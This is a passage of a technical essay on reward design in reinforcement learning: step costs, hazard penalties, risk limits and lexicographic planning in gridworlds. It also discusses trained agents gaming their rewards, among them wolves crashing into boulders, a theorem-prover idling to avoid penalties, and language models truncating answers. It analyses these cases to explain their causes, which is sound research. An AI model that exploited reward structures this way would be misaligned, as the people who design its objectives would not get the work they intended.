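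$$c_\pi = (G+H)\,\frac{h_\pi - h_0}{T_0 - T_\pi}.$$

The numerator and denominator are both positive, so $c_\pi$ is too. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so these values have a minimum, $c_0$. The cautious policy is optimal at any step cost between zero and $c_0$. In the fire-pit grid, $c_0$ is 0.0274 for an agent that starts at (1,1) and 0.0221 for one that might start in any square.

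The argument requires a finite number of policies. Suppose instead that a driver can choose any small amount $\epsilon$ of extra speed, which shortens the trip to $10 - \epsilon$ steps and raises the chance of a crash to $\epsilon^2$. The best choice is $\epsilon = c/(2(G+H))$, so lowering $c$ brings the risk as close to zero as the designer likes, but any positive $c$ leaves some risk.

Kolobov and colleagues prove a similar result by raising the penalty for failure instead of lowering the step cost. Above some finite penalty, the optimal policies are those that first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise the average cost of successful trips. Only the ratio of the step cost to the penalty matters, so a large penalty has the same effect as a small step cost. $T$ averages over all trips, including failed ones, so the two approaches may break ties differently when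 some risk is unavoidable.

They know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, but they found it easy to guess in practice. On 21 benchmark planning problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was also optimal under the infinite-penalty criterion. Solving the problems with this penalty was at least ten times faster than first maximising the probability of reaching the goal and then minimising the cost.

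A designer who can calculate $h_0$ can also find a suitable step cost without listing every policy. The designer solves the problem at a trial step cost and checks the hazard probability of the resulting policy. If that probability is above $h_0$, the designer halves the step cost and tries again. The designer can stop at the first success, because lowering the step cost further never increases the hazard probability. In the fire-pit grid, a first trial at 0.04 gives a hazard probability of 1.4% from the start state, and a second at 0.02 gives zero.

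Minimizing the hazard probability can make the agent more cautious than the designer wants. If a shortcut saves 1,000 steps and adds a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the pit, the agent refuses it only when the step cost is below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ (with $G = H = 1$). Many designers would want the agent to take it. A step cost this small also causes the planning and learning problems described earlier.

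### When a time limit leaves no suitable step cost

With a time limit, the step cost has to be large enough to make the agent leave but small enough to keep it off the dangerous route. These two requirements can conflict.

Let $G = 1$, $H = 10$ and $N = 50$. A safer route takes 40 expected steps and has a 20% hazard probability. A riskier route takes 10 expected steps and has a 30% hazard probability. Both always finish within the limit. The returns are:

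| Step cost | Idling: $-50c$ | Safer route: $-1.2 - 40c$ | Riskier route: $-2.3 - 10c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | **−1.00** | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| 0.0367 | **−1.83** | −2.67 | −2.67 |
| 0.0575 | **−2.88** | −3.50 | **−2.88** |
| 0.12 | −6.00 | −6.00 | **−3.50** |

The safer route beats the riskier one only when the step cost is below 0.0367, and it beats idling only when the step cost is above 0.12, so no step cost makes it optimal. The agent idles when the step cost is below 0.0575 and takes the riskier route when the step cost is higher.

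The designer can widen the range of step costs at which the safer route is best by raising the step limit. Idling then incurs a larger total step cost, while the comparison between the two routes stays the same. The range is very narrow with a limit of 73 steps, but runs from 0.02 to 0.0367 with a limit of 100.

Another option is to change the rewards. With $G = 1$, the safer route loses 1.2 points on average before any step costs, so by the rewards alone the task is not worth attempting. Raising $G$ above 2 creates a range of step costs at which the safer route is best, even with the 50-step limit. If $G$ is above 2.5, the safer route has a positive expected value, and any positive step cost below the upper limit works.

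### Plotting the policies

A graph of the policies shows why some are never optimal. Each policy is a point, with expected steps $T$ on the horizontal axis and hazard probability $h$ on the vertical axis. Lower points are safer, and points further left are faster. Policies with the same return lie on a straight line with slope $-c/(G+H)$, and raising the step cost makes this line steeper. The optimal policy is the last point the line touches as it slides down and to the left.

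The *convex hull* of the points is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. However steep the line is, the last point it touches lies on the lower-left edge of the hull. A policy inside the hull is therefore never optimal, even if no other single policy is both safer and faster.

In the time-limit example, the riskier route is at (10, 30%) and the safer route is at (40, 20%). Idling never ends in the pit, but it misses the 1-point goal, which lowers the return as much as a hazard probability of $1/11$ would, so its point is (50, 9.1%). The line from the riskier route to idling passes through 14.3% at 40 steps. The safer route is above this line, so it is inside the hull.

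*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), which studies computing tasks on drones, proves the general result for any number of objectives combined with fixed weights. Some choices in that problem are discrete, such as where to run a task, and they help create gaps between the achievable outcomes. Discrete choices also help create gaps in a grid, where the agent can go up or right but not in a direction between them.

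*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Under Stochastic State Transitions* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives an example called Space Traders. A trader flies to another planet with a shipment and returns with the payment. On each leg, the trader can take a slow route that never fails, a faster route with a 10% chance of failure, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails 15% of the time. The user wants the fastest policy with a success probability of at least 88%.

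| Outward leg | Return leg | Success probability | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 100% | 22 |
| Faster | Slow | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleporter | Slow | 85% | 8.5 |
| Teleporter | Teleporter | 72.25% | 0 |

The best deterministic policy for this user is the faster route out and the slow route back. But if success is worth 1 point and each unit of time subtracts $c$, that policy is not optimal for any $c$. The trader takes the slow route both ways when $c$ is below 0.0111, teleports out and takes the slow route back when $c$ is between 0.0111 and 0.015, and teleports both ways when $c$ is above 0.015. The success probability therefore drops from 100% to 85%, skipping the 90% policy.

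### Hazard probabilities that no step cost produces

The fire-pit grid has a similar gap. For an agent that starts at (1,1), the optimal policy's hazard probability jumps from 3.6% to 18.9% when the step cost rises past 0.7311. No step cost makes a policy with a hazard probability between these two values uniquely optimal.

Some deterministic policies do fall in the gap. In one, the agent goes right from the start and takes the shortcut, but moves left instead of up if it slips into (4,1). This policy ends in the pit on 12.2% of trips and takes 6.20 steps on average, so it is faster than the 3.6% policy (6.33 steps) and safer than the 18.9% policy (5.91 steps). But a random mixture of those two policies that also averages 6.20 steps ends in the pit on only 8.0% of trips, so the 12.2% policy is inside the hull.

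At a step cost of exactly 0.7311, the policies with hazard probabilities of 3.6% and 18.9% are equally good, as is any mixture of them. They differ only at the starting square, where the safer policy goes up and the riskier one goes right. If the agent goes right 42% of the time and up otherwise, its hazard probability is 10% and it takes 6.15 expected steps. The designer has to specify the 42%, because every other mixture is equally good for the agent at this step cost.

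*Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that if randomised policies are allowed, every policy that no other policy beats is optimal for some set of weights. But choosing the weights may leave the agent with several tied policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that, in processes judged by their average cost over time, moving between neighbouring corners of the hull requires randomising in at most one state. In the fire-pit grid, that state is the starting square.

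Randomising isn't always acceptable, because users may prefer the more consistent results of a deterministic policy, as Vamplew and colleagues point out. In Space Traders, teleporting out on 65% of trips, taking the slow route out on the rest and always returning by the slow route succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 units of time on average. This beats the best deterministic policy on both measures, but the success probability is 85% on trips that start with teleporting and 100% on the others.

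### The step cost as the multiplier of a risk constraint

Suppose the designer wants the fastest policy whose hazard probability is no higher than a limit $\Delta$. A standard way to handle such a limit is to add a charge for risk to the expected number of steps and minimise

$$T + \lambda\,(h - \Delta).$$

The number $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. It converts risk into steps, so a higher $\lambda$ makes the agent accept a longer trip for the same reduction in risk. The agent in the fire-pit grid minimises $cT + (G+H)h$. Dividing by $c$ gives $T + \frac{G+H}{c}\,h$, so

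$$\lambda = \frac{G+H}{c}.$$

This is the inverse of the price of risk, $c/(G+H)$. The term $\lambda\Delta$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is chosen. A designer who sets the step cost therefore sets a multiplier without choosing the risk limit it is supposed to enforce.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start instead from a limit on risk, which they define as the probability of ending in an error state. Their agent controls processes such as a chemical plant's feed tank. They multiply the ordinary return by a weight, subtract the risk, and increase the weight until the risk exceeds the limit. They write that Fulkerson, Littman and Keim sketched a similar approach in 1998, scaling a uniform step cost to make the agent reach its goal faster.

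With a 10% limit in the fire-pit grid, this search goes through hazard probabilities of 0%, 1.4%, 2.7% and 3.6%, then jumps to 18.9%. The designer has to stop at 3.6%, although the limit allows almost three times as much risk. The agent then takes 6.33 steps instead of the 6.15 it would need with the 10% mixture.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation with Provable Guarantees* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) adjusts a multiplier after every trip of a simulated warehouse robot. A collision raises the multiplier, and a trip without one lowers it slightly. With a 10% limit, the increase is nine times the decrease, so the changes balance when one trip in ten ends in a collision. The best policy under such a limit is generally a mixture of policies, so the robot meets the limit on average, but the policy it uses on a particular trip may exceed it.

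If the designer wants a single deterministic policy, adjusting the multiplier may not find the best one within the risk limit. With a 12.5% limit in the fire-pit grid, the 12.2% policy is allowed and faster than the 3.6% policy, but no multiplier selects it. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) first finds the best multiplier, then works through the next-best policies at that multiplier until it finds the best one that meets the constraint.

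### Why no step cost suits every problem

A step cost that works in one problem can fail in another, even when the second problem has a completely safe route. Fix any positive values of $c$, $G$ and $H$. Now build a corridor in which moves always work, the pit is one move from the start and the goal is $n$ moves away in the other direction. By the distance rule for jumping off a cliff, the agent enters the pit when

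$$n > 1 + \frac{G+H}{c}.$$

At $c = 0.04$ and $G = H = 1$, the agent enters the pit if the goal is more than 51 moves away. At $c = 0.0001$, the threshold is 20,001 moves. With a smaller step cost, the same problem still occurs, but only in longer corridors. A step cost of zero avoids this but does not prevent idleness.

A designer can still choose one step cost for a limited group of problems. Let $T_0$ again be the expected number of steps under the cautious policy. When some risk is unavoidable, the earlier upper limit on risk becomes

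$$h \le h_0 + \frac{c\,T_0}{G+H}.$$

Suppose the cautious policy takes at most 200 expected steps in every maze the agent will face, and $G = H = 1$. A step cost of 0.0001 then adds at most one percentage point to the unavoidable hazard probability. To choose this cost, the designer needs an upper bound on the cautious policy's expected number of steps, but not the layout of each maze.

Changing the hazard penalty instead of the step cost does not solve the general problem either. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example in which bad states do not end the episode. The agent chooses between two actions:

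- The first action always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal.
- The second action gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the goal without visiting a bad state.

The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever visiting a bad state, so it should always choose the second action. The goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state costs $r$, and the discount factor is 0.8. Measured from the step after the choice, the first action is worth $0.8 - r$. Getting stuck costs $r/(1-0.8) = 5r$ in total, so the second action is worth $0.8(1-p) - 5pr$. The second is better when

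$$(1 - 5p)\,r > 0.8p.$$

At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. At $p = 0.3$, the left side is negative for every positive penalty, so none works. Raising the penalty only gives the agent more reason to choose one certain step in a bad state over a 30% chance of staying in one forever. This failure occurs because the penalty applies at every step spent in a bad state, so it does not arise with a terminal fire pit, where the penalty applies only once.

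### A guarantee that needs discounting

A weaker guarantee does hold in every environment with a terminal goal and terminal hazards. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, divide states into three tiers: obstacles, background and goals. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, their condition is

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the total discounted reward for staying in background states forever. Wandering forever must therefore be better than receiving the obstacle reward immediately and worse than receiving the goal reward immediately. With a step cost $c$, a goal reward $G$ and a hazard penalty $H$, the condition becomes $-H < -c/(1-\gamma) < G$. The second inequality holds automatically for any positive step cost, so the condition reduces to

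$$c < (1-\gamma)H.$$

For $H = 1$, the step cost must be below 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and below 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Russell and Norvig's step cost of 0.04 is low enough at $\gamma = 0.9$ but not at $\gamma = 0.99$. The upper bound approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which fits the finding that no positive step cost works everywhere without discounting.

Under this condition, the optimal policy is never *dominated*. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two. Zhou and colleagues treat all undominated policies as acceptable and do not rank them.

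In their proof, Zhou and colleagues show that, under the condition, reaching the goal one step later always lowers a trip's return, and hitting an obstacle one step later always raises it. A policy that dominates another therefore has a higher expected return, so a dominated policy cannot be optimal.

For example, when $\gamma = 0.9$, $G = H = 1$ and the step cost is 0.04, falling into the pit after five steps is worth −0.754 and falling in after six is worth −0.719, so the agent benefits from delaying the fall. At a step cost of 0.2, which breaks the condition, the same falls are worth −1.410 and −1.469, so an agent that will fall anyway benefits from falling sooner.

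The condition is stricter than the intuitive rule that rewards should rank the goal above background states and background states above obstacles. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule on Russell and Norvig's grid with $\gamma = 0.9$. They randomly sampled 1,000 sets of rewards that followed the rule, and 90.5% of the sets produced dominated policies. In one of their examples, lava is worth −1, a background state −0.9 and the goal 0. The resulting policy is dominated because it does little to reach the goal and also avoids the lava poorly.

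The exact percentage depends on how the rewards are sampled. By a rough calculation, if three numbers are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and assigned in the intuitive order, only about 8% of the sets meet the tiered condition. Most fail because the middle term multiplies the background reward by ten at $\gamma = 0.9$, so that reward has to be close to zero. Rewards that miss the condition can still produce an undominated policy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of −1 for lava, −0.1 for a background state and +1 for the goal, which lies on the boundary.

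### Undominated policies can still be risky or idle

A policy can avoid being dominated just by having a better chance of reaching the goal early, however dangerous it is later. Suppose a risky route takes 2 steps and ends in the pit 40% of the time, while a safe route always reaches the goal in 20 steps. Neither route dominates the other, because the risky route is more likely to have reached the goal after 2 steps (60% versus 0%) and the safe route is more likely to have reached it after 20 (100% versus 60%).

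With $\gamma = 0.9$, $G = H = 1$ and a step cost of 0.04, the rewards meet the tiered condition. The risky route is worth 0.086 and the safe route −0.230, so the agent takes the risky route despite its 40% chance of ending in the pit.

The Berkeley gridworld program's default settings also meet the tiered condition, but under them the agent takes the shortcut past the pit when it is at (3,1).

The guarantee also allows idling. In the earlier gamble, with $G = 1$, $H = 10$ and a 50% hazard probability on the only way out, the tiered condition permits any step cost below 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent idles if the step cost is below 0.45 and gambles if it is above. Neither policy dominates, because idling never ends in the hazard and gambling sometimes reaches the goal.

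## Do trained agents show the same effect?

Trained agents sometimes run into hazards when every step has a cost, but this doesn't show that the hazard is the best plan. An agent that has never reached the goal can learn to end the episode in a hazard at a step cost far below the thresholds calculated so far, because in training it has otherwise only wandered until time ran out. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the designer has to change the rewards if the hazard is optimal, while an agent that hasn't found the goal may only need to explore more.

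### When the agent has never reached the goal

Suppose an episode stops after $N$ steps, a hazard is $d_H$ moves away and the agent has never reached the goal. By the earlier formula for gambling under a time limit, with $h = 1$, the hazard looks better than wandering when

$$c > \frac{H}{N - d_H}.$$

The goal reward $G$ drops out because the agent has never received it.

In the fire-pit grid, the pit is about five moves from the start, allowing for slips. With a limit of 100 steps, it looks better than wandering at any step cost above $1/95$, or about 0.0105. An agent that knows the grid doesn't head for the pit from the start until the step cost exceeds 1.5643, which is about 150 times higher. The gap is smaller in the two cliff grids, but still large:

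| Problem, from the start | Hazard is the best plan when $c$ is above | Hazard beats 100 steps of wandering when $c$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-pit grid | 1.5643 | 0.0105 |
| Textbook cliff, made terminal | 7.69 | 1 |
| Five-by-five cliff with $G = H = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.0101 |

A longer time limit lowers the second threshold. On the textbook cliff, a limit of 200 steps halves it to 0.5, so the usual step cost of 1 makes jumping look better than wandering. With discounting and no time limit, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)H$, so rewards that meet the Tiered Reward condition also avoid this problem.

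Whether an agent falls into the trap depends on how hard the goal is to find. In the fire-pit grid, an agent that moves at random from (1,1) with no time limit reaches the goal before the pit on 35% of trips, so it soon finds the goal. In a large maze, random moves might reach the goal once in a million episodes, so the agent would have plenty of time to learn that ending the episode early loses fewer points.

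A designer can remove the trap by making $H$ larger than $cN$. In the fire-pit grid with $c = 0.04$ and $N = 100$, a hazard penalty of 4 is enough. The larger penalty also makes the agent more cautious after it has found the goal, because it will accept only 0.8 percentage points of added risk to save a step, down from 2.

*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to set such penalties as multiples of the step cost. The penalty for each more serious kind of failure is a fixed multiple of the penalty for a less serious one. For example, with a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 10, the penalty is 1 for a step through a bad region and 100 for the worst kind of ending, which equals the cost of 1,000 steps. When moves always work, the multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid a bad region. The designer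 must not also apply the ending penalty to time-outs, because an agent that can't find the goal would then incur it either way and could save step costs by ending the episode early.

### Is the hazard really the best plan?

A designer can tell the two causes apart by calculating the best policy and comparing it with the trained agent's behaviour. Jueng (2026) does this in *Q-Learning Lab* with a five-by-five teaching grid. Moves always work, the goal is eight moves from the start, and two terminal pits are each four moves away. By default, the goal earns 10 points, a pit loses 10 and each other move costs 0.1.

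Jueng changes the reward for entering a pit and leaves the step cost alone. With a pit reward of +5, the agent ends in a pit in all ten training runs, although at the tool's discount factor of 0.95, going to the pit is worth 4.00 from the start and going to the goal is worth 6.38. The agent chooses the pit because it has explored too little. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774, so at +20 the agent is right to enter it, and the fault is in the reward.

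The starting values help explain the failure at +5. The agent begins with an estimate of zero for every action in every square. Once it has found a pit worth 5 points, the route there looks better than any untried action, so it explores other routes only when it makes a random move.

The same check works for the step cost. With the default pit penalty of 10, going to the pit from the start is optimal only when the step cost exceeds 4.89. An agent that knows only about the pits and endless wandering would prefer the pit at any step cost above 0.5. If a trained agent in this grid chose the pit at a step cost of 2, the error would come from its training.

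### The wolf that ran into boulders

The wolves' failure in a wolf-and-sheep game that spread widely on the Chinese internet seems to come from too little training. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, a wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for hitting a rock and 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned that hitting a rock lost fewer points than an unsuccessful chase.

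A crash carries the same penalty as ten seconds of delay, so a wolf that never catches anything should hit a nearby rock rather than chase sheep for much longer than ten seconds. A skilled wolf should keep chasing, because a sheep caught after $t$ seconds is worth $10 - 0.1t$, which is better than the −1 for a crash if the chase is shorter than 110 seconds.

Most wolves in training are somewhere in between. A chase that lasts 30 seconds on average and succeeds with probability $p$ is worth $10p - 3$, which is better than immediately crashing into a boulder only when $p$ is above 20%. A wolf that succeeds 10% of the time loses 2 points per chase on average, so crashing is better at its current level of skill. The wolf has already found the goal but still needs practice, and it gets none when it runs into boulders.

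One of the designers, Sdust, blamed the small number of training iterations, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training. This fits the explanation that the wolf chose the boulder because it had not yet learned to hunt. If the boulder had been the best plan even for a skilled wolf, more training would have made the wolf choose it more consistently. But ChinAI gives no catch rates or time limit, so this plausible explanation rests on an anecdote.

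### A robot arm and a self-driving car

The cause is harder to identify in a robot-arm experiment. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated arm must reach a target without passing through pillars. The reward includes a step cost of 0.05, a collision penalty of 0.2 and a penalty for distance from the target. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the policy's collision rate rose to 100% during training without a safety term that discouraged the arm from approaching the pillars.

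The researchers describe this as a failure to learn and do not attribute it to the step cost. But the collision penalty of 0.2 equals only four step costs. If the preliminary runs used the same values, an arm with more than four steps left could lose fewer points by hitting a pillar than by continuing, even without the distance penalty. Any reward for reaching the target would weaken this incentive. A collision rate of 100% is consistent with both explanations. Calculating the best policy or repeating the runs with a much larger penalty would help distinguish them.

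In the main experiment, collisions do not end the episode, and the arm loses 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. Based only on the step cost and the collision penalty, the arm should accept a detour of up to four steps to avoid one step inside a pillar.

The designer of a self-driving car can ask how often the car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) apply this question to published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. For example, if a completed trip is worth 10 points, a crash loses 100 and a parked car scores zero, driving scores higher on average than parking as long as the crash probability is below $10/110$, or one crash in every 11 trips (about 9%).

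A step cost raises this limit if staying parked lasts longer than making the trip. With a step cost of 0.1, an average trip of 100 steps loses 10 points, while a car that stays parked for a 200-step episode loses 20. Driving now has the higher expected return up to a crash probability of $20/110$, or about 18%. The designer may have added the step cost only to get the car moving, but it has also doubled the limit.

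### How a step cost can help the agent find the goal

A step cost can also improve exploration, which can make the undiscovered-goal trap less likely. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning in deterministic problems. They compared a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere with a penalty of 1 for each action, with all value estimates starting at zero. With the goal reward alone, the agent explores at random until it happens to reach the goal. With the penalty, the estimated value of each action it tries falls below zero, so it prefers actions it has not tried yet.

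This can rule out the trap for an agent that stores a separate value for every action in every square. Suppose moves always work and there is no goal reward. Then all rewards are zero or negative, so starting estimates of zero are never too low. Each update moves an estimate towards the immediate reward plus the best estimate at the next square. If no estimate is too low before an update, none is too low after it, so the agent's estimates never fall below the true values.

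The agent will settle on the pit only after its estimates for every alternative have fallen to the pit's value or below. The true values of those alternatives must then be no higher than the pit's, so the pit is an optimal choice. If the goal has a positive reward, zero may be too low a starting estimate, and the designer can restore the guarantee by starting the estimates at $G$.

The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that use neural networks, because an update after one move can change the estimates for many other states, including states the agent has never visited. Methods that compare the total scores of whole episodes also lack this preference for untried actions. If no sampled episode reached the goal, the shortest one may have the best score.

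A step cost can also make good actions easier to recognise. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* includes an environment where the agent can move only left or right. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gap in value between the better and worse action is about 0.0024 with only a goal reward and 0.0485, roughly 20 times larger, with only an action penalty. Using both increases the gap only slightly, to 0.0509.

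In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) report related evidence from a neural-network agent. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to leave a valley. The researchers extended the valley to make the exit harder to find, and at random times during training they returned the car to its starting point without erasing what the agent had learned.

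When the only reward was 1 point at the exit, a moderate rate of resetting helped the car find the exit more often and learn sooner. The researchers ran 2,048 replicates at each reset rate in this setting, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance. When the car instead lost 1 point per step, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates made performance slightly worse. The researchers conclude that exploration was no longer the main obstacle, because the penalty gave the agent information after every move.

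MountainCar has no fatal hazard, however, so the car can end the episode early and avoid further step costs only by reaching the exit. The experiment supports using a step cost to help exploration, but it can't show how an agent would balance that benefit against the risk of falling into a nearby pit.

Resetting has an advantage over a step cost when there is a hazard. On a windy cliff grid where a fall returns the agent to the start, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn found that resetting sped up learning without changing the policy the agent eventually learned. A larger step cost might also speed up learning, but it can move the best route closer to the edge.

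The size of the step cost matters as well as its presence. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) tests several fixed step penalties in a grid where the reward comes from a language model's judgements of the agent's states. When the agent received these judgements directly as rewards, many of the penalties prevented it from learning to complete the task. The paper's own method was much less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

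The agent can collect direct rewards by remaining in states that the language model rates highly. The step penalty has to outweigh those rewards, so a small penalty may leave the agent with a reason to stay, while a large one may obscure the feedback. The experiment averaged only three runs per setting, and its learning curves don't distinguish agents that idled from agents that failed in other ways.

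### Penalties on long answers

Language models that reason at length before answering present a similar problem. Each *token*, a word or part of a word, takes time and money to produce, so a developer may want to subtract a small amount from the model's reward for each token it produces. Stopping early is like jumping into the pit, except that the only penalty is usually losing the reward for a correct answer.

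Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that such a penalty may teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem, and that a single penalty value is unlikely to suit every problem because some need much longer answers than others. Their experiments reward only correctness and format, so they do not test these claims, but their figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model show how the conflict could arise.

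| Benchmark | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Full answer beats giving up when the cost per token is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 4,842 | 0.00017 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 12,104 | 0.000027 |

The last column assumes that a correct answer earns 1 point and that giving up immediately earns nothing. At a cost of 0.0001 per token, a full attempt at an average MATH-500 problem is worth 0.36 points, while an attempt at an average AIME problem loses 0.89, so the model would do better to give up on the harder problems. At 0.00002 per token, giving up is no longer the better choice, but the cost takes less than a tenth of a point off a typical MATH-500 answer, which may be too little to make the model more concise. Problems within each benchmark also differ from these averages.

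Fatemi and colleagues did observe very short answers in one experiment without an explicit length penalty. They trained the model on four Olympiad problems it could not solve, using GRPO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Every answer scored zero, so the rewards did not favor any answer over another. The model's answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

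They suggest that this was caused by another part of the training objective, a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. Shorter answers probably incurred less of this penalty. If so, it acted as an unintended step cost on a model that had never reached the goal.

Fatemi and colleagues used a different method, PPO, to train a model on four unsolvable problems, and gave every answer a reward of −0.5. The answers became longer. PPO averages the loss over the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer has a smaller penalty per token. A model's response to repeated failure can therefore depend on the training method as well as the reward.

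GRPO also makes the size of an explicit length penalty irrelevant when every answer fails. Suppose a wrong answer of $L_i$ tokens scores $-cL_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives

$$\frac{-cL_i + c\bar L}{c\,\sigma_L} = \frac{\bar L - L_i}{\sigma_L},$$

where $\bar L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths. The cost $c$ cancels out. If three wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their adjusted scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, whether a token costs 0.001 or 0.000001. Any positive cost then pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers. Reducing the penalty helps only in groups that also contain correct answers.

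### Penalties that lead to inaction

Penalising mistakes can cause the opposite problem to an excessive step cost. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to prove theorems with Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. In one version, the model lost points for steps that Lean rejected but gained nothing for completing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs.

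The best way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing, a form of idling that occurs because the penalty applies to bad actions and not to the passage of time. An agent in the fire-pit grid with a pit penalty, no goal reward and no step cost would also have no reason to leave.

Li and Shi added a reward for measurable progress on the proof. Two of the three runs still collapsed, and the third reached complete success. No run collapsed in the versions that rewarded valid steps or progress and had no penalty.

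Penalties worked much better when training also rewarded finishing the task. On a benchmark of computer tasks, Li and Shi combined a penalty for harmful commands with a reward for completion, and trained a smaller model five times. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model was no longer avoiding errors by doing nothing. Its success rate was still only 9.7%, compared with 12.2% for training on the outcome alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

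Li and Shi also tested a per-step cost in a four-stage file-handling task that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time. The cost made training less effective, and they consider it useful only for very long tasks. The model may have learned to stop too soon because it had so few early successes, but other causes could also explain the slower learning.

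## What can replace the tuning of a single step cost?

Instead of tuning a step cost, a designer can rank safety above speed, let the agent give up for a fixed penalty, cap the probability of failure, or score each trip with a utility function. These methods lead to different choices in the fire-pit grid. Most need the transition probabilities in advance, and some need much more computation than ordinary planning.

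### Safety first, then speed

Lexicographic planning compares policies by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues apply this rule to a class of problems they call iSSPUDE, in which the agent may be unable to avoid dead ends (states from which it can no longer reach the goal) and failure has no finite penalty. They average cost only over the trips that reach the goal.

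They solve these problems in two stages. The first finds the highest achievable probability of success, $P^*(s)$, from each state. The second keeps only the actions that preserve this probability and finds the cheapest policy among them, using adjusted transition probabilities:

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$

The adjustment gives each move the probability it has among successful trips. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a 90% chance of success and a state with a 30% chance. The action succeeds 60% of the time, and 75% of those successes pass through the first state, so the adjustment raises the probability of moving to that state from 50% to 75%. The adjusted problem has no dead ends, so ordinary value iteration can solve it.

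In the fire-pit grid, the first stage leaves the agent only the wall-bumping actions in (3,2) and (4,1), and the second stage selects the same risk-free policy that a very low step cost produces. The designer needs no penalty or risk limit, and any positive step cost gives the same policy. But the agent refuses a 1.4% risk that would save one step, and would refuse the same risk even if it saved a thousand steps.

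Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that lexicographic planning can accept an arbitrarily long delay for an arbitrarily small gain in safety. In their river problem, a person can cross by a distant bridge or swim, with a waterfall downstream. The river grid is 5 squares wide and 100 long. If the current pushes the swimmer downstream on 40% of moves, walking 20 squares upstream before swimming takes 45 steps and ends at the waterfall about once in 2.3 million trips. Lexicographic planning still chooses the bridge route, which takes 201 steps.

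The first stage is also hard to compute because every move in it has zero cost. Bellman's equation can then have several solutions, as in the example with rooms A and B, and the algorithm needs an extra check to find the right one. In Kolobov and colleagues' tests, lexicographic planning was slowest relative to planning with a finite penalty when the agent could avoid every dead end.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* still puts safety first but also counts the cost of failed trips. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, relaxes that priority. His agent learns separate values for breaking rules and for completing its task. It keeps every action whose rule-breaking value is within a margin $\delta$ of the best, then picks the one with the highest task value. In a simulated taxi grid, an agent with a margin of one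 violation cut across a pavement square to earn a higher reward, while the strictly lexicographic agent did not.

The margin is hard to choose because it applies to each decision separately. Suppose an agent in the fire-pit grid judges each action's danger by assuming it will play safely afterwards. A margin of 2 percentage points makes no difference because it still rules out moving up from (3,2). That move carries a 10% chance of slipping into the pit, although it would add only 1.4 points to the risk measured from the start. If the margin is just over 10 points and the agent minimises expected steps, it takes the bottom route and ends in the pit on 12.2% of trips.

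### A penalty for failure and the right to give up

Kolobov and colleagues' other option, fSSPUDE, assigns a finite penalty $D$ to failure and lets the agent give up in any state for the same penalty. Because the agent can always give up, a state from which it can still reach the goal never has a higher cost than a dead end.

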